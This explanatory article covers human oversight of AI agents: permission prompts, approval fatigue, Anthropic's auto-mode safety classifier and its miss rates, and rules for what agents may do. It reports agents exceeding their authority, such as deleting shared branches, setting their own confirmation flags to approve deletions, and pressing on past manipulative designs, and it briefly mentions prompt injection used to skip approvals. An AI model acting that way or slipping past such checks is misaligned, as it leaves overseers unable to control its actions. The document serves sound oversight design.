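# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents: from reviewing outputs to designing and supervising agents

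## What in-the-loop and on-the-loop control mean

Under human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts without waiting for permission while a person supervises it and can stop or correct it. Under human-in-the-loop control, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and registers the result. Engineers worked out the underlying ideas in the 1970s for undersea robots and other remotely operated machines. Military planners and human rights lawyers later applied the loop names to weapons, and software developers now apply them to AI agents, which can take hundreds of steps for each instruction. Approving every step would make the person the slowest part of the process, but without those approvals the person needs another way to control the work.

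### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for its user to send. Developers usually build an agent by putting a language model inside an ordinary program. The model produces a request to use a tool, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next request, until the task ends. A tool call is one such action, such as running a command or sending an email. A trace is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. The stated reasoning is text that the model generated, and it may not match what actually produced the action. An agentic workflow is a process in which one or more agents carry out most of the steps.

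The most natural place to control an agent is the tool call, where generated text takes effect in the world. The program running the agent can hold a call until a person answers a permission prompt, which is a request to approve that one action. It can execute the call immediately and show it to a supervisor, the person responsible for watching the agent and intervening. Or it can execute the call with nobody watching, which is out-of-the-loop operation.

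### One agent under three kinds of control

A hypothetical building-supplies firm receives about 200 invoices a week and has an agent pay them. For each invoice, the agent opens the email, finds the matching purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and submits a payment to the bank. The first three tool calls only read information, and the fourth moves money. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends an invoice for $8,400 that cites a genuine order but gives a new account number. The agent finds the order, accepts the new number and prepares to pay.

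If the firm keeps a human in the loop, the agent pauses before making the payment, and a clerk in the accounts office gets a permission prompt showing the supplier, amount, order and account. The agent waits as long as the clerk takes to respond, and the clerk can stop the fraud at any point before clicking "approve".

With on-the-loop control, the agent submits the payment itself and moves on to the next invoice. The clerk has a screen that lists the day's payments, perhaps with a mark beside any account number that has changed, and buttons to cancel a payment or pause the agent. The firm has arranged for the bank to release its payments in one batch at five o'clock, so the clerk has until then to cancel the $8,400 payment. If the clerk is in a meeting all afternoon, the payment goes through.

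When humans are out of the loop, the agent makes the payment without anyone checking it. The firm learns of the theft weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. The last chance to prevent the error was before the agent started, when someone could have barred it from paying any account number less than thirty days old.

The clerk's control in this example depends more on the five o'clock batch than on the screen. If the bank settled transfers instantly, the clerk could stop the agent's next payment but not the fraudulent one. On-the-loop control over an action requires a delay between the action and its irreversible effect, and somebody usually has to build that delay in. In-the-loop control has a different weakness, because a clerk can approve a payment without checking it. The clerk can't notice a changed account number if the prompt leaves it out. By the fortieth prompt of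 the morning, the clerk may also have stopped reading them, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control predates those terms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms for MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do varied jobs on the seabed alone. Operators on the surface had to control clumsy arms despite murky water and delayed signals.

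They favoured supervisory control. A machine with sensors, motors and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls. Engineers at the laboratory divided the person's part into four roles: planning, ordering the machine to act, making adjustments while monitoring it, and intervening.

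T. L. Brooks, then writing a thesis at the laboratory, was developing one such system, SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, an operator would use dedicated buttons to enter a short program that made the arm grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and measure the resisting force. If the force exceeded a set level, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go and turned it again. After entering the program, the operator could start it and watch. The operator could take immediate control of the arm by pulling on the control stick, or press a STOP button to freeze all movement until signalling for it to continue.

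When the operator took over from the computer, the position of the control no longer matched that of the arm, which had moved while the computer was in charge. The system needed a separate transition state to resolve the mismatch. A supervisor who halts an agent at step 140 of a task has a similar problem, because files, accounts and half-finished transactions have changed since they last looked.

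Sheridan and Verplank also set out a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and executes it if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

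The border between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control lies between level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the person stops it.

### The loop in weapons policy

The best-known version of the division into in, on and out of the loop comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. The US Air Force had already used the middle term in a forecast, quoted in the report, that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring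 the execution of certain decisions".

Human Rights Watch wanted to ban what it called fully autonomous weapons, including on-the-loop weapons with so little human supervision that they were effectively out of the loop. The C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, gave its operator a veto. Peter W. Singer, a robotic warfare expert quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the operator had half a second to use it and that few would challenge the machine. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even a wrong one, automation bias. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator monitoring Germany's Mantis gun could override it at all. Israel's Iron Dome was formally in the loop because an operator had to give the command to fire, but that operator also had to decide almost instantly for the interception to work. With no time to think,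 requiring an operator's approval can provide as little control as a veto.

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Department of Defense issued its own categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can override it.

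The Department of Defense specified the permitted uses of each category. Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal force. Human-supervised weapons could select targets other than people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous. Any autonomous weapon could apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. Three senior officials had to approve any other use before formal development and again before fielding.

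The Department of Defense reissued the policy as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) and renamed the middle category "operator-supervised". The new version also deleted the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but this changed little because, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted, the text defines an operator as a person. For anyone designing a supervisor's screen, a more useful change is the added statement that trained operators should be able to understand interfaces readily, for instance because the interfaces clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

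In both versions, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out the overlap. The 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes systems that an operator can override but that need no further input after activation. On this view, adding a supervisor does not make a weapon less autonomous. Similarly, a clerk with a cancel button can stop a bad payment, but the invoice agent still selects whom to pay.

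The match is looser for in-the-loop weapons, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* equates only roughly with the semi-autonomous category. Its example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, shows why. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio link. The operators approved a target and left much of the rest to the drones. A firm makes a similar choice when it has a clerk approve a batch of forty payments, or a plan for the week, instead of each payment.

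| Loop term | Nearest Sheridan–Verplank level | Nearest Pentagon category | The $8,400 payment if the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 5 | Semi-autonomous | Never leaves the firm |
| On the loop | 6, or 7 where the person can stop only later actions | Operator-supervised autonomous | Leaves at five o'clock |
| Out of the loop | 8 to 10 | Autonomous, with no supervising operator | Leaves, and the firm finds out by accident |

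The Directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS. Horowitz (2025), who had been the official responsible for the policy, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders still cited this nonexistent requirement. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders can exercise that judgment when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, as well as at the moment of firing. A firm likewise exercises most of its control over an on-the-loop agent before the agent acts.

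### A different loop in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often use "human in the loop" in a different sense, to mean that people help train the model. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples it would learn most from, and people label them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's outputs, and training shifts the model toward the outputs they prefer. These people influence what the model will tend to do later, but they don't control any particular action while it is pending. If the firm's clerk spent a week marking old invoices as genuine or fraudulent so that a developer could train the agent on them, a machine-learning researcher could fairly call that human-in-the-loop work, but the trained agent could still pay the fraudster with nobody watching.

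Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, take up a further distinction from Natarajan and colleagues, who argue that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop are really "AI-in-the-loop". In such a system, a person makes the decisions and the AI supplies analysis or recommendations. The firm's software would fit this description if it only highlighted odd invoices and a clerk made every payment by hand. It would then be judged by whether the clerk makes better decisions with it, whereas the paying agent is judged by whether the payments are right. The main danger with the highlighting software is that the clerk relies on it too much.

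### Loose labels and mixed control

Cheng and Cheng use "human in the loop" broadly. They propose a shared software component that any agent can call when it needs a person, and whose designers specify when to involve someone, whom to involve, what that person does and through which channel. The person may approve or reject an action, or supply context and corrections. In lower-risk cases, the person may only monitor or audit "without direct intervention". This definition lets a vendor sell a product as human-in-the-loop even if its user can only watch, or read the trace the next day. Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, that product is on the loop if the user has a stop button that works in time, and out of the loop otherwise.

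Labels can also understate the control people have. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each target, which is in-the-loop control. The hardware could have supported either arrangement, so the difference lay in how people ran the drone. A buyer can tell which kind of control a product offers by finding out what happens to an action if nobody responds, and how long after the action starts a person can still prevent its effect.

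The type of control will often vary within one product. Cheng and Cheng describe a hybrid in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, such as actions with a large financial impact, cases unlike any the system has handled before, or decisions in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The firm could let its agent read emails unmonitored, let it add payments under $1,000 to established accounts to the five o'clock batch while the clerk monitors them, and require approval for everything else. "In the loop" and "on the loop" then describe individual tool calls rather than the whole workflow.

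How well a hybrid works depends heavily on the rule that decides which calls go to a person. The agent in the example found nothing wrong with the fraudulent invoice. A rule that alerts the clerk when the agent reports low confidence would have let the $8,400 payment through, because the mistake that led to the payment would also have made the agent confident. A fixed rule that sends every changed account number to the clerk would have caught it.

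The sorting can also change over time. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take them alone, and that frequent overrides may call for tighter constraints. The second inference is safer, because an override usually means that someone looked at the action, while a long run of approvals can come from a reliable agent or from a reviewer who has stopped reading.

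### The supervisor's tasks

The MIT engineers expected that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the demands on the remaining ones would grow. Their four roles survive in the supervision of agents, with additions at both ends. A clerk who approves every payment has one task. The person who supervises the same agent keeps part of that task, listed first below, and takes on five more, listed in roughly the order in which they arise:

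1. Approve the actions that still need a person's consent, such as payments to new or changed accounts.
2. Set limits before the agent runs, including how much it may spend, whom it may pay and which systems it may open.
3. Design tests that show whether its work is good enough, for example a set of old invoices with a few known frauds among them. Whoever does this acts as the agent's evaluator, and in a small firm that is often the supervisor too.
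4. Watch the agent at work, through the payment list and, where something looks odd, the trace.
5. Intervene while it can still make a difference, by cancelling a payment, pausing the agent or correcting its instructions.
6. Answer for the result, to the supplier, the auditor and in some settings a regulator, including for payments that nobody approved.

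## Approving actions one at a time

Approval is the most familiar of these tasks, and agent products still rely on it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production agent systems it covered asked people to approve actions while the agent ran. Four months later, the AI company Anthropic published evidence that people who approve actions this way miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic made an automated check the default approver in Claude Code, its coding agent.

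### How a permission prompt works

When the model requests a tool call, the program that runs the agent, often called the host, checks the request against a set of rules to determine whether to prompt a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a typical sequence in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The host holds those remaining calls until the person answers. If the person refuses, the model can try another approach. Claude Code's prompts also offer "don't ask again", which turns one approval into a standing allow rule.

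In its original default setting, Claude Code could read files in its project but needed explicit approval to edit them or run a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as delete a folder or install a program.

Other hosts may never ask the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) tested seven hosts with a dummy tool that deleted notes. In one version, the tool carried only an annotation, and the host decided whether to involve the user. Five hosts deleted the note without asking, one blocked the deletion and one asked the user. In another version, the tool deleted a note only if the request included a confirmation flag. In the same five hosts, the model set the flag itself, so the agent confirmed its own action.

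Permission settings can also be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the relevant permission was set to "Needs approval". They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Anyone who relies on approval prompts as a safeguard would benefit from testing them with an action that should trigger one.

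### What the approver has to know

A person judging an approval prompt has to work out what the action will do and whether the user wanted it, and often can't determine either one from the text of the command.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what "clean" deletes. The approval prompt looks the same whether the command will delete a folder of temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

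Wu and colleagues tested how much an approver's information matters by having a language model approve or block an agent's commands. In half of the test tasks, the tool that the user had asked the agent to run hid something destructive. The other half were harmless versions with the same request and command. When the model saw only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 52.0% of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a short report of what had changed before it decided. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the model no longer blocked any harmless tasks. A human approver who sees only the command lacks the same information. In 31 of the 290 reports of agents damaging files analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed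 a command without its effect on the files.

The user's intention can be just as hard to establish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A reviewer could fully understand the delete command and still not know whether the user had meant only the copies on their own machine.

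Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an approver has to keep in mind at each decision: the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done, the current state of the task and what could go wrong next. They argue that current interfaces don't help approvers keep track of all this. The approver is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. For the clerk with the $8,400 invoice, a good approval prompt would at least show the supplier's old account number beside the new one.

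### Why repetition wears attention down

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. A developer who reads every request spends nearly three hours for each dangerous one they find. Approving requests without reading them saves that time and makes no noticeable difference until a dangerous one arrives. Because dangerous requests are rare, approvers get almost no feedback that would keep them careful, and each harmless approval makes the next one feel safer.

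Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. Automation bias can affect even the first one, because the agent has already selected an action and the easiest response is to accept it. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but they won't help a person who trusts the agent's judgment over their own.

Many developers say they don't read the requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the real figures are probably worse. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

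In the same survey, though, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. That suggests a reviewer might do reasonably well if prompted only for unusual or destructive actions.

Few studies have measured the decline itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated how reviewers tire but left a study of real reviewers as the next step.

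### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article. That alone doesn't prove users are careless, since nearly all the requests may have been safe. For contrast, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do push back in some settings. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between 3% and 39% is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions users approve.

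Many users avoided prompts altogether, which is better evidence that the prompts had stopped working. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

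Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run either way. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) decides instead of a person.

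The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester encountered only one planted command, so the comparison is between testers who encountered it early and those who encountered it late, and these groups may have differed in other ways, such as how fast they clicked. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Much of that may be due to automation bias or to a lack of interest in a test project whose files belonged to nobody.

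### What the human layer added

People often defend permission prompts by arguing that two layers are better than one, so a person should keep approving actions even where an automated check exists. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these two figures and the totals.

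| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 and missed 110 (10.4%). The classifier alone missed 116 (11.0%). Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have lowered the miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 76 points for adding the classifier to a person.

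The testers also added less to the classifier than their overall catch rate of 13.6% would suggest. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands (11.0%) that got past it. That would have left about 100 commands missed by both, or 9.5% of the total. Instead, they caught 6, leaving 110. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed.

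So the commands that were hard for one layer were, on average, hard for the other, which is unsurprising if both judged mainly from the text of the request. Safety arguments for layered defences sometimes multiply the layers' miss rates, which would have overstated the protection here. The error would have been small only because the human layer contributed so little.

### How far the result carries

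With 1,053 testers, chance would probably shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the testers resemble people at work. They had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues who would be harmed. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful about the coding task but gave them little reason to protect the machine. A developer protecting a real project might do considerably better.

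The experiment could also have made detection easier than usual because the planted command was clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the agent was doing. In real sessions, a harmful command tends to look like a sensible next step. An obvious command is easier for the classifier to flag, too. The catch rates also mean little without a rate of false alarms, which Anthropic did not report for the study, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier article reported that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls made by the company's own employees.

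Anthropic designed the study, published it and sells the product. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that users on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation wears people out and that auto mode is better. But Willison also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, pointing out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

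### Independent studies of approval

The best result for human reviewers comes from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

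Several differences probably contributed. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for, so refusing was routine. The participants took 142 seconds in all, or about eight seconds a decision. They had no real money or data at stake, just as Anthropic's testers had no real code at stake, so low stakes can't be the whole reason for the 13.6%.

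However, the 59.6% is not quite a detection rate. In the same group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have thought it was a good idea. Only 7 of 34 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. Those participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. They did no better than the first group, though they should have if fewer prompts made people more alert. This suggests that reducing the number of prompts will not by itself make people good reviewers. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is little evidence about long sessions. A third group, which wrote standing rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people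 who approved each action. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that human review helped. The study exposed browser-operating agents to 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as settings that share the user's data by default. Without supervision, agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, or recognised it and went ahead to finish the task. A person who could watch and override the agent helped it avoid more of these designs, but supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and the pairs still fell for some designs. People and agents tended to fail for different reasons, whereas Anthropic's testers and classifier failed on many of the same commands. This helps explain why the person added more to the pairing in this study than in Anthropic's.

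In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. The study concerned finished code, not permission prompts, but it shows why a reviewer's assurance that they looked is weak evidence that they checked effectively.

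None of these studies repeats Anthropic's experiment with developers working on their own projects. Until one does, the 13.6% is best read as a result for people with little at stake answering a long run of technical prompts.

### Automatic checking as the default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

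In auto mode, tools that only read information run without the classifier's review, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those later. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationale can't sway the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. A developer who watches such a session is on the loop, but one who leaves it running overnight is out of the loop until there are enough blocks to trigger a request for approval.

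Anthropic supported the change with data from real use as well as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Seriously harmful" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so some of the gap may reflect who uses auto mode and for what.

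Independent tests have found conditions in which the check does much worse than 89%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did evaluate, it still missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attributed the difference from Anthropic's figures to a different workload. They ran the test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

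Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October, using other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Of the tasks that hid harm inside a tool, 62.7% ended badly, compared with 71.6% for the same agent run in a separate test program with no approval at all. Because the models were substituted, these results don't measure the product as sold. But the weakness they exposed comes from the design. The check judges a command before its effects are known, and so does a human approver.

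### Why high-stakes changes still go to a person

In its announcement that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

A check that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands may be acceptable when the worst outcome is an overwritten scratch file, but unacceptable when it is the permanent loss of a customer database. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the shared history of the code. The classifier has to infer what the user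 meant, so a user who checks each action carefully has information it lacks. Anthropic concedes that for such a user, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The testers could not easily supply it, because they had not chosen the project and the planted command was unrelated to anything they intended. An engineer who runs a live system knows which database is the real one and whether a backup exists. That engineer may also face only a few such changes a week, too few to cause approval fatigue.

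That is a reasonable argument, but none of these studies tested it. To halve the classifier's 11% miss rate, a reviewer would have to catch 58 of the 116 commands it allowed, and the testers caught 6. A firm that wants its clerk to approve every payment to a changed account can make the clerk more likely to catch a false request by sending the clerk only these payments to approve, showing both account numbers, and requiring a call to the supplier on a number already on file. It can test whether the clerk checks the requests by occasionally planting a harmless false one.

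## Setting an agent's limits and agreeing its plan

Someone has to set an agent's limits before it starts, because a supervisor can stop a running agent but has little time to work out where its limits should lie. That person writes rules, such as one that sends every changed account number to a clerk, and decides what the agent may do while someone watches and what it may never do.

### Deciding what to approve, supervise or forbid

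CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on adopting agents in May with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and, according to CyberScoop, expect the system's designers rather than the agent to decide which actions those are. An agent may not recognise its own mistake, as with the fraudulent invoice, and an attacker could hide instructions to skip the approval in an email the agent reads (prompt injection).

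IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, but the building-supplies firm can cancel a payment until five o'clock, and a $40 payment to a regular supplier is low stakes. If the firm required approval for every payment, the clerk would again get 200 prompts a week. So the designer has to consider how soon a harm becomes permanent and how many times the agent will act, as well as how large the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it.

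A designer can take each kind of tool call through these steps:

1. Forbid the action if the task doesn't require it, or if the firm could not accept its worst outcome even once.
2. Estimate the harm from one wrong action. If it is trivial, let the agent go ahead and check a sample later.
3. Work out whether someone would notice a wrong action and stop it before the harm became permanent. If so, supervise it.
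4. If not, either build in a delay that makes supervision possible or require approval.
5. Consider the volume. Cap any action that does little harm once but a lot of harm a thousand times. If a rule would produce more approval requests than a person can read properly, narrow it.

The hypothetical firm might end up with the following rules.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Time to reverse it | Volume | Rule |
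|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an established account under $1,000 | Up to $1,000 | Until five o'clock | 150 a week | Supervise |
| Pay a new or changed account | The whole invoice | Until five o'clock | 5 a week | Approve |
| Email a supplier with a query | Minor embarrassment | None | 30 a week | Supervise, with a cap of 20 a day |
| Delete a supplier's record | Days of work to rebuild it | None without a backup | Almost never | Forbid |

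Supervision is not enough for a payment to a changed account. Like any other payment, it waits until five o'clock, so the clerk has hours to cancel it. But a well-made fraudulent invoice looks normal on the payment list, so the clerk would have no reason to cancel, and the firm would find out only when the real supplier complained.

Some approvals are needed regardless of cost because, as Cheng and Cheng point out, regulation may require a person's involvement. They also suggest matching the person to the request, for example a manager in the right reporting line for a payment and a compliance officer for a regulatory question. Approval of a payment is worth little if it comes from someone who has never dealt with the supplier.

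### The timing test

Supervision can prevent a harm only if:

**time to notice + time to react < time until the harm becomes irreversible**

The time to notice includes the wait before anyone looks at the screen and the time they need to recognise the problem. The time to react includes deciding what to do, finding the right control and waiting for it to take effect. The designer should use slow but realistic times, because the clerk will take longer than average on busy afternoons.

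Suppose the clerk opens the payment list once an hour, takes five minutes to read it and needs two minutes to cancel a payment. In the worst case, 67 minutes pass between a bad payment and its cancellation. Payments the agent submits before 3:53 pass the test, and later ones may not. The firm could hold anything submitted after 3:50 for the next day's batch, or have the clerk make a final check at 4:45. Either would take less work than approving every payment. The C-RAM operator's half-second veto fails the same test, and a better screen would not fix that.

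The agent also keeps working during those 67 minutes. If it sends the wrong email 20 times a minute, it will have sent 1,340 by the time the clerk stops it, whereas a cap of 20 a day would limit it to 20. The cap reduces the harm from a late reaction, though it does not help the clerk notice any sooner.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety, since the clerk may look at a bad payment and see nothing wrong. The times also change as the number of payments grows or the clerk takes on other work. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and timing a few cancellations would be a simple way to start.

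### When a review pays for itself

When losses are frequent but modest, a firm can calculate whether human approval is worth its cost. In an example with invented figures, an online shop's agent issues refunds and gets 1% of them wrong. Having a person review refunds before they go out costs $1 per refund and catches half of the errors.

Out of 1,000 refunds, ten are wrong. Reviewing them all costs $1,000 and prevents five errors, or $200 for each error prevented. Review therefore pays only if an error costs the shop more than $200. In general:

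**break-even cost of an error = cost of a review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)**

This leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also refuse 2% of the good refunds, and each of those refusals costs $10 in complaints, the break-even cost rises to about $240.

The result changes a lot if the errors are clustered. Suppose one refund in ten involves a foreign currency, and those refunds contain nine of the ten errors. The error rate is then 9% for foreign-currency refunds and about 0.1% for the rest. If reviewers catch few errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, the break-even cost moves the other way.

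| Refunds under review | Error rate | Share caught | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 50% | $200 |
| Foreign-currency only | 9% | 50% | $22 |
| All others | 0.11% | 50% | $1,800 |
| All, with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers | 1% | 13.6% | $735 |

A shop that loses $100 on each error should review only the foreign-currency refunds, even though it would review nothing if it went by the overall average.

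Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose that over 10,000 refunds, two faulty software updates each cause 50 wrong refunds, and there are no other errors. When a reviewer catches a wrong refund, the shop pauses the agent and fixes the fault. Reviewing every refund costs $10,000 and prevents about 98 of the 100 errors, at $102 each. Reviewing a random tenth costs $1,000 and prevents about 65, at $15 each. Reviewing the rest as well costs another $9,000 and prevents 33 more, at about $270 each. When one fault causes many errors, a person who checks a sample and can stop the agent is often better value than a person who approves everything.

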